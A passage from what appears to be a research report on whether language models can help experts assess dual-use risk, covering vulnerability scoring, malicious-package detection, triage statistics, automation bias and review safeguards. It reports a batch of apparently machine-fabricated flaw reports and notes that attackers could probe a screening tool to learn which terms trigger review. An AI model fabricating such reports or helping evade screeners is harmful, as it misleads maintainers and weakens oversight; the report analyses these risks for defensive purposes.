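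Ma and colleagues reduced the error on early reports to 0.72 points. Their system first discards irrelevant reports and sentences. A large language model then answers the four questions about how an attack works, for which the evidence is scattered through the text, and a small trained classifier answers the other four. In a test with 38 irrelevant reports for every relevant one, the first step found nearly all the relevant ones, and 98% of the reports it kept were relevant. Recognising that a report concerns security seems much easier than scoring it.

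### How much human scorers disagree

People who score software flaws professionally also disagree with each other, especially on certain criteria. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), 196 CVSS users each scored four items. On the scope criterion, they split roughly 60 to 40 for each of the five flaws that the researchers analysed. Two of these were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in a victim's browser through a trusted website. For both, the official guidance supports the minority's answer. If the majority's answer were the reference standard, a model that followed the guidance would be marked wrong on scope for those two flaws.

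Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same items again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) changed. The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose items that experts find contentious.

About 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documentation. Participants who used it while scoring were more accurate, but years of experience with CVSS made no difference. A language model could have an advantage because its prompt can include the full guidance every time.

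But guidance cannot supply missing facts. Participants complained of too little context 67 times about the three impact criteria (confidentiality, integrity and availability), 18 times about attack complexity and 16 times about privileges required. They made only eight such complaints about attack vector and three about user interaction, the two criteria on which GPT-5 was most accurate. Missing context therefore seems to make rating harder for both people and models. Scope drew only nine such complaints, but many people found the concept itself confusing.

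Organisations also disagree about scores. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's scores with those from software companies and other bodies that report flaws. The scores differed for at least 61% of the about 44,000 flaws with scores from both sources. Some of these differences are legitimate. For example, a company may give a flaw a lower score because its product has a protective feature switched on by default.

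Dixit and colleagues' model matched the NVD's scores more often than these organisations did, but it had been trained on earlier NVD scores, and the two comparisons used different flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on one organisation's scores can lose up to 40% of their accuracy on another's. They suggest that such models may learn an organisation's appetite for risk instead of the severity of the flaws. A dual-use assessor calibrated on a single expert panel could likewise learn that panel's appetite for risk.

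A model can't reproduce some scores from the text alone. Among the flaws Microsoft had published, there were 159 groups in which every flaw had the same description, type of weakness and product. In 75 of these groups (47%), Microsoft had given the flaws different scores. The people who set those scores may have known things the descriptions left out, but a model that reads only the description can't tell the flaws apart.

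NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may assume the worst when key information is missing. This rule is workable for a confirmed flaw, but in a dual-use assessment it would give a high score to almost every tool whose developers never mention misuse, including SudsFold, the fictional detergent-enzyme program. Assuming the best would give nearly all of them low scores. A rubric for software therefore needs to specify which missing facts count against a tool and which leave a criterion unanswered.

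### Detecting malicious packages

Programmers build software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public collections such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Attackers sometimes upload packages that steal data or install other malware. Automated detectors look for these malicious packages, and people can confirm the detectors' findings by examining the code.

*MalGuard* (2025) tested a detector on all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. The detector flagged 144 packages, of which 113 proved malicious and 31 were false alarms, or about one false alarm per 2,000 packages scanned. Reviewers examined only the flagged packages, so the trial does not show how many malicious ones the detector missed. In a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages, the detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false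 alarms a day. Only about 55% of the packages it flagged were malicious, but reviewers can easily check four or five packages a day.

Both are specialised detectors, and a general-purpose language model may not do as well. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language models raised frequent false alarms on security tasks and gave different answers on different runs. Even a model with 99% specificity would have flagged about 640 harmless packages in the MalGuard trial, more than five for every malicious one.

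Of MalGuard's 31 false alarms, 25 were test demonstrations that used suspicious functions, such as those for downloading data and launching other programs, but did no harm. The other six were pranks, including a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages. These errors resemble the refusals of legitimate biology requests that contain alarming words, though with software a reviewer can run the code in isolation and watch what it does.

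None of this measures dual-use risk. A good detector should clear a legitimate fuzzer because it doesn't harm the person who installs it, but a dual-use assessor has to consider how that person might use it to harm others.

### Classifying software for export control

Export-control lists come closer to dual-use assessment because governments write them to keep sensitive technology from hostile users. The main international list for dual-use goods belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) calls the list's definitions vague, though many entries specify precise technical limits. For example, it was unclear whether a program that scans for security flaws could be exempt as necessary for maintenance or repair.

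Published error rates for language models on export classification are hard to find. Even a perfect classifier would determine only a tool's legal status, not its misuse risk. The Wassenaar Arrangement does not cover software in the public domain, whereas the Global Risk Index treats free availability as a reason for more concern about a biological tool. A hacking tool that anyone can download might therefore be exempt from export controls and still deserve a high dual-use rating. Export decisions would be a poor reference standard for misuse risk unless researchers first separated the criteria for what a tool can do from the exemptions.

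### Running a tool instead of reading about it

Researchers have better evidence for assessing software than for assessing biological tools. They have tens of thousands of scored software flaws, compared with 57 rated biological tools whose names are secret. They can also compare the scores with real attacks, because the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. They can usually run a program safely on an isolated computer, whereas testing a design for a harmful protein may require making the protein.

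A hoax in July 2026 shows why running the code matters. Someone published reports of 55 flaws, many of them in SQLite, a widely used database program. The reports looked plausible, and several received critical scores. The software company Red Hat gave one the maximum score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6 a day later.

Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, examined six of the SQLite reports for the security company JFrog. Berger built the affected versions in isolated environments and ran the attack code from each report, but none of it crashed the program. For three of the six, however, errors in the attack code stopped it before it reached the supposed flaw, so those three failures proved little by themselves.

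The source code was more conclusive. One report cited line 3,555 of a file with only 2,706 lines, and two cited functions that SQLite's developers added in later versions. JFrog concluded that 54 of the 55 reports were fabricated, probably by a language model. MITRE, which manages the catalogue, appears to have rejected the whole batch, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026).

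A model that scored these reports from their text could have applied CVSS perfectly and still been wrong, because the flaws they described did not exist. Models might also help expose such fakes. According to a post on the SQLite User Forum (2026), the software company SUSE said that Claude judged many of the reports to be fabricated. It is unclear whether Claude had access to the source code.

An AI agent could also test a tool's potential for misuse. For example, it could install a fuzzer, run it on programs with known flaws, and compare the results with those from existing fuzzers. This would measure what the new fuzzer adds to existing ones, which is rarely documented. The agent could also record how much configuration the fuzzer needed, which is some evidence of the skill a user would need.

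Such tests have their own sources of error. If the agent fails to install the fuzzer, the tool may be difficult to use or the agent may have made a mistake. If it succeeds, a beginner without an agent might still fail. Results may also depend on the choice of test programs, since a fuzzer that performs badly on image software might do well on network software.

People would still have to check the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner. Some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs that are not security problems. VulnCheck also sells information about security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but that figure covers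 a much larger set. The gap may partly reflect different views of what counts as a security flaw.

An agent can answer many questions about what a program does by testing it instead of reading about it, but it still needs documents for the rest of a dual-use rating. For example, a test might show that a new fuzzer finds twice as many flaws as its rivals. Whether that helps software makers more than criminals depends on who adopts the fuzzer, how quickly the makers can fix the flaws, and which systems are affected, none of which the agent can observe in an isolated test.

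Documents also help decide what to test. A manual may describe an optional feature that the agent would not otherwise have tried, and the source code may contain one that the manual omits. The manual and the code can both change with every release, so a rating should name the version it applies to. Once someone has designed the tests, an agent could repeat them on each new version and alert an expert when the results change.

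## When can automated assessment support expert review?

A language model may be accurate enough to set the order in which experts review tools, but far too inaccurate to decide which tools they can skip. If experts will eventually review every tool, a wrongly low score only delays a review, but if they skip low-scoring tools, the same error could leave a dangerous tool undetected.

### The triage arithmetic

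Two formulas show what a first sorting would save and what it would miss. N is the number of items and p is the share of them that are concerning:

flagged = N[p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)]

missed = N × p × (1 − sensitivity)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 tools are concerning and a model has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The model would flag 45 of the concerning tools and about 143 harmless ones, so experts would review about 188 tools instead of 1,000 and miss five concerning ones. If they reviewed 188 tools at random, they would find only about nine of the 50. Even a model with many false alarms can therefore direct experts' limited time much better than chance.

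The model in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Compared with that model, this one finds five more concerning tools but gives experts about 53 more tools to review.

Experts have to read almost as many tools when concerning ones are rarer. If only ten of the 1,000 were concerning, experts would still read about 158 tools to find nine of them, because almost all the flags would be false alarms. Raising the specificity to 95% would cut that number to about 59.

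The formulas count every miss equally. But missing five borderline tools may matter less than missing the most dangerous one, so test results should also list the tools the model missed.

### Why sensitivity is hard to prove

The Global Risk Index rated 13 tools Red. If RAND ran a model on them and it flagged all 13, RAND could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model's sensitivity is above about 79%. A model with a true sensitivity of 79% would flag all 13 about 5% of the time, since 0.79¹³ is about 0.05. If the model missed one, the lower bound would drop to about 68%.

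To show a sensitivity above 90%, a model would have to catch 29 out of 29 concerning tools. For 95%, it would need to catch 59 out of 59. These bounds assume that future tools will resemble the ones in the test, which is doubtful in a field that changes this quickly. The test also has to include harmless tools, because otherwise a model that flagged everything would pass.

The alternative is to audit the tools the model did not flag. The invented example has 812 of these, including the five misses. If experts read 100 of them at random, they have about a 48% chance of finding at least one miss. To raise the chance to 95%, they would have to read about 365, which would take much of the time the model had saved.

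An audit that finds nothing is also weak reassurance. If 22 of the 812 tools were concerning, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. If the model had caught 45 concerning tools and missed these 22, its sensitivity would be 67%, not 90%. All these figures assume that the auditors recognise every concerning tool they read, although experts often disagree about borderline cases.

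Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on tools that scored just below the cut-off. If four of the five misses were among 200 such tools, reading a random half of the 200 would find at least one about 94% of the time. But this won't catch tools that scored much lower. SudsFold, the fictional detergent-enzyme program, might get the lowest possible score because its paper never mentions misuse, and only a random sample of all the low-scoring tools could catch it. A sensible audit would include both tools near the cut-off and a random sample of the rest, and would combine the results over several years.

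### Ordering the queue, excluding items and reading second

A model can rank the items for experts to review, exclude some items, or give a second opinion on items that experts also read.

| Role of the model | Errors people can tolerate | Errors that do damage | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the queue | Items in the wrong order, if experts reach them all in time | A dangerous item at the end of a queue that nobody finishes | Concerning items usually rank above harmless ones |
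| Excludes items | A moderate number of false alarms | Any miss, because nobody reads the item | High sensitivity on many local cases, and regular audits of excluded items |
| Reads second | Misses, if experts judge independently | Wrong advice that changes a correct expert rating | Experts' results with and without the model |

Using automated scores to decide which tools experts review first needs the least evidence, and it is close to what RAND plans for its Risk Index Observatory. However, if tools arrive faster than experts can review them, the lowest-ranked tools are effectively excluded without being labelled as excluded. A time limit would help. For example, experts could review any tool that had waited six months, whatever its score.

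Using a model to exclude items saves the most work but is the hardest use to justify. When Wang and colleagues tested models that screened medical papers, the better one had a sensitivity of 80%, but this was based on only 80 relevant papers, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 70% to 87%. People checked any decision that a model rated below 80% confidence. That rating was text the model generated at the end of its answer, not a calculated probability, so it may be a poor guide to which decisions are wrong.

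According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, has a more cautious way to exclude grant proposals. It uses language models to score them and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick review. It rejects a low-scoring proposal without a full review only if both experts judge it weak.

A dual-use assessment could apply the same rule to the 812 unflagged tools. If two people quickly read about every tool and each independently caught 70% of the concerning ones, the average number of missed tools would fall from five to about 0.5 (5 × 0.3 × 0.3). This would take 1,624 quick readings, and it would help less if the readers tended to miss the same tools as the model or knew that the model had given a tool a low score.

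In breast screening, an AI model can be used to add cases for review but not to remove them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. Under such a rule, the patient is no worse off if the AI misses a cancer, and a false alarm only takes up meeting time. A dual-use panel could likewise let a model send a tool back for discussion but never clear one. This arrangement would not save expert time unless the model replaced a human reader.

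### Do experts correct wrong advice or follow it?

Expert review is a safeguard only if experts notice when the model is wrong. They may fail to notice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Nobody appears to have measured this bias in dual-use assessment, but in medical studies, experts corrected some of the wrong advice and followed the rest.

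Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Experienced and confident experts relied on the AI less.

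There was no second round without AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency. People who score software flaws also change many of their ratings when they repeat the task.

Advice can do far more damage when it is often wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct but only 46% when they were wrong, and inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than real screening systems have, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but not how often it happens in practice.

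A missing warning can also mislead experts. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that a second reader's misses are harmless only if experts cannot see its results while they work. An expert who opens the SudsFold paper knowing that the model scored it 1 may read it less carefully.

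Training does not reliably prevent experts from being misled by a model's errors. In one trial, 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn an incorrect opinion if it came from the AI. They also made more corrections when they knew whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist (19.1% vs. 13.6%).

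The extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's errors. Final decisions were correct less often when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. Whether they followed the AI or a radiologist, the second readers removed about half of the false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed.

Whether the experts corrected an error seems to have depended on how easily they could recognise it. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses. In dual-use assessment, an expert can expose an invented quotation with a quick search, but a wrong judgement that a tool adds little to existing software is harder to recognise.

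Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias in expert review. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for this bias came from paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no automation bias used such experts and tasks. Still, dual-use experts would often be assessing tools outside their speciality, and much of their work is prediction, which the same survey notes can increase automation bias when it is difficult.

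Experts may also lose skills that they no longer practise. In four Polish centres that Sánchez discusses, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the fall. If AI use caused it, experts who read only what a model has flagged might also become worse at spotting the tools the model misses.

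### Does it help to rate first?

Experts can record their own rating before they see the model's. Deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Showing the model's reasons is less dependable, because explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. Order also affected consumers in *First Impressions* (2026), where AI summaries swayed their opinions more when shown before other users' reviews than after them.

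But relying less on AI does not always lead to better decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) assigned 70 physicians to see a GPT-4 system's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on average before seeing the AI's answers and 82% afterward. Those who saw the AI's answers first scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. The physicians who saw the AI's answers first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to patients.

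This likely happened because the model was good at the task. It scored 87% alone, so anything that led physicians to follow it would tend to raise their scores. Nobody knows whether a model is better than experts at judging dual-use risk, so the result is a weak argument for showing experts the model's risk score first.

The trial also found that the physician's answer can influence the AI's. When the AI had seen the physician's three initial diagnoses, all three appeared in its supposedly independent answer in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. The AI was sometimes influenced even when instructed to disregard the physician's answer. To get an independent second opinion, the assessor has to give the model the document without the expert's rating.

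Dual-use panels have another reason to rate tools before seeing the model's scores, which is that their private ratings are the only independent evidence of whether the model is accurate. Experts who see a score first may agree with it only because it influenced them.

In triage, however, experts who receive only flagged tools already know that the model rated them as risky. Organisers could hide the scores and mix in some randomly chosen unflagged tools without identifying them. The experts would then have to judge each tool on its merits, and their reviews of the unflagged tools would help check whether the model had missed any risky ones.

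Warnings can also help after the expert has seen the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. About half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Dual-use work has no comparable benchmark figure, and the traffic light could be green for a dangerous tool if the models make the same mistake.

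### What the Swedish mammography trial tested

The best evidence that AI can safely reduce the amount of reading experts do comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading.

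In a breast screening trial, an AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. About 90% of examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so each examination needed an average of about 1.1 readings instead of two. This is consistent with the trial's measured 44% fall in workload.

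The most important question was how many cancers the screening missed, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out an increase of more than 18% with AI, which was within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

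A radiologist looked at every examination, and the AI determined only whether a second radiologist should look too, so this is not evidence for letting a model exclude items. In a dual-use version, one expert would review every tool, and the model would determine which tools get a second expert. That would be too slow for all 1,131 tools in the Index, but it might suit a funder with a manageable number of proposals.

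The trial also had many known cancers against which to measure sensitivity, whereas nobody has a comparable collection of dangerous biological tools. Cancer is uncommon in screening, but the trial included so many women that the AI group had about 420 cancers, counting those found at screening and those that appeared later. Even with that many cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 76.4% to 84.2%.

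Errors are easier to discover in cancer screening than in dual-use assessment, because a missed cancer usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it and a laboratory confirms the diagnosis. Attackers may never use a dangerous tool that received a low rating, and if they did, investigators might not learn which software they had used. The absence of known attacks therefore does not show that the low ratings were right. Records of exploited flaws help software assessors, but they do not cover most misuse of legitimate tools.

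Screening systems need continual checks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, the distribution of scores differed from that in earlier tests, so they had to recalibrate the cut-off. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of another system gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Any rule that depends on the top score would need a new check after such a change, even though the change looks like an improvement.

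### Proposals for ethics and biosafety committees

Language models could also help committees that review research. In *Development of application-specific large language models to facilitate research ethics review* (2025), Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that ethics committees are often slow and inconsistent. They propose models trained further on ethics literature and an institution's own records, with access to current rules. The models would screen applications before review, prepare preliminary analyses and check decisions for consistency, while people would make the final decisions. The proposal calls for pilot studies and has not been tested, and it concerns research on people rather than dual-use risk.

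Checking consistency is the most promising of these uses for dual-use review because two five-member committees could easily treat the same project differently. A model could find similar past projects and identify one for which the committee had required extra safeguards. The members could then decide whether the difference in treatment was justified. A model trained to predict the committee's decisions would be riskier because it could learn to repeat past mistakes.

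*Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a working prototype that screens experimental protocols for automated laboratories that customers use remotely. It examines the whole protocol, since steps that look harmless separately may be worrying together. It applies ten fixed checks, with an optional review by a language model, and sends protocols with missing information or serious warning signs to a person. Gault built it for a research competition and tried it on eight example protocols, but did not measure its accuracy.

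In this design, any threat level the language model returns replaces the one from the fixed checks, although the findings of those checks stay in the report. The design would be safer if the model could raise the level but not lower it.

Models may be useful sooner in the US audits of up to a quarter of negative attestations, the statements that a project raises no dual-use concern. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attestations are wrong. A random audit of 250 would find about 12 or 13 of the 50. If a model performed as well as the one in the triage example, auditors could read the 188 attestations it flagged and 62 others chosen at random, and find about 45. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a short attestation may leave out the relevant facts. Auditors would still need the random sample, since researchers might learn which wording avoids a flag.

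Review could also begin earlier. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public research funder, recommends that researchers seek "independent expert advice and independent oversight" for work with misuse risks, including AI in research on pathogens or toxins, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*. Before a tool exists, there is no paper to assess, but reviewers can question the developers, who can still change their plans. A model could compare a proposal with a checklist and draft questions about anything missing, which is useful even if it cannot judge the answers.

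*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that countries set up dual-use screening by institutions within the first year of a national programme. The framework does not call for language models, but a model's warnings would need to go to a committee with the authority to act on them.

### Conditions for each step

Sharpton and colleagues suggest deciding how carefully to check a model's output based on how easy it is to verify, how well the user knows the subject and how serious an error would be. By this standard, the five steps of a dual-use assessment need different safeguards.

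| Step | What the model could do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the items | Search broadly and remove clearly irrelevant results | Test it on a local list of known tools. Keep doubtful items. Have people audit a random sample of rejected ones. |
| Extracting facts | Fill in a form, with a quotation for each answer | Check the quotations and a sample of the blanks. Keep "not reported" separate from "no". Process confidential documents only on approved systems. |
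| Scoring each criterion | Suggest scores and order the queue | Compare its scores with local experts' private ratings. Fix the model version, prompt and cut-off, and retest after any change. Send uncertain or blocked cases to an expert. |
| Combining the scores | Nothing; ordinary software applies the rule | Have a named person approve the rule and cut-off. Show how many criteria have no score. |
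| Deciding what to do | Collect the evidence and point out disagreements | Have a named person or committee decide and record the reasons. Limit access to detailed ratings. |

Local validation means testing the model on the kinds of documents the organisation receives. A model that works well on published papers may do worse on grant proposals or code repositories. The test should cover the whole procedure, including the experts, since a model's accuracy alone does not predict how well people will use it.

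Confidentiality may limit the choice of model. Grant proposals contain unpublished ideas, and a proposal for risky biology may contain details that should not circulate. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* therefore tested open-weight models that funders could run on their own computers, without sending documents to an outside company. However, the organisation has to secure the computers itself, and it cannot judge the local model's performance from the results of a stronger commercial one.

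The named person needs enough time and authority to disagree with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend partly on accountability. Someone who has to approve 200 ratings in an afternoon is formally accountable but cannot check them. Recording how often experts overrule the model would help to reveal inadequate checking, because experts who never overrule it either have an extremely accurate model or have stopped checking its ratings.

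### The case for more automation

Strict conditions for using automated assessment have a drawback because most tools, including 1,074 of the 1,131 in the Index, currently get no expert rating. For these tools, the realistic alternative to a model's rating may be no rating. A model that finds 70% of the dangerous ones would be an improvement, provided that nobody assumes the unflagged tools are safe.

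Delays in review can do harm. Once developers release a tool's weights, they cannot recall the copies, so a warning before release is much more useful than an accurate rating a year later. Slow reviews also hold up harmless research, including work on vaccines and treatments.

Adding a person does not always improve a model's results. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on difficult diagnoses, while physicians who could use it scored 76%. If a model had a similar advantage in dual-use assessment, requiring experts to approve its ratings might make the ratings worse.

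GPT-4's better performance is a good reason to test models against experts, but not yet to remove the experts. The researchers could tell that GPT-4 was better because they had a scoring guide based on expert knowledge of the cases. For dual-use risk, nobody has shown that a model outperforms experts, and there is no agreed way to measure whether one does.

For now, organisations can automate actions that need few resources and are easy to reverse. They could use a model to request missing information from developers, put a tool on a watch list or move it up the review queue. A watch list would let experts return to a tool when new evidence appears. People should still decide whether to declare a tool safe, restrict access to it or stop a project.

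### The danger of publishing the ratings

A public list of the most dangerous tools could save an attacker from searching hundreds of papers for useful tools. Automation increases this danger because it can produce ratings for thousands of tools, each with a written explanation. The explanation may be more hazardous than the rating if it describes how someone could misuse the tool and which obstacles remain.

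Any organisation that runs its own assessment would need to restrict access to the details, as RAND plans to do with its Observatory. The restrictions should cover the model's explanations and logs and the experts' comments, as well as the final ratings.

Access to the assessor can be a risk. Gault warns that an attacker could submit different versions of a protocol to a screening program and learn which terms trigger a review. A public calculator for biological tools could have the same weakness. Limiting the number of submissions, verifying users and giving only broad feedback would make such probing harder, but also make the calculator less helpful to honest developers.

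Keeping ratings secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them and developers from fixing problems they haven't been told about. An organisation could publish its rubric, error rates and totals for each category of tool, while giving developers their own ratings privately. Independent reviewers with secure access could check a sample of the unpublished material. Developers whose tools received a high rating would also need a way to challenge it, especially if a model's rating was based on a misreading of their paper.
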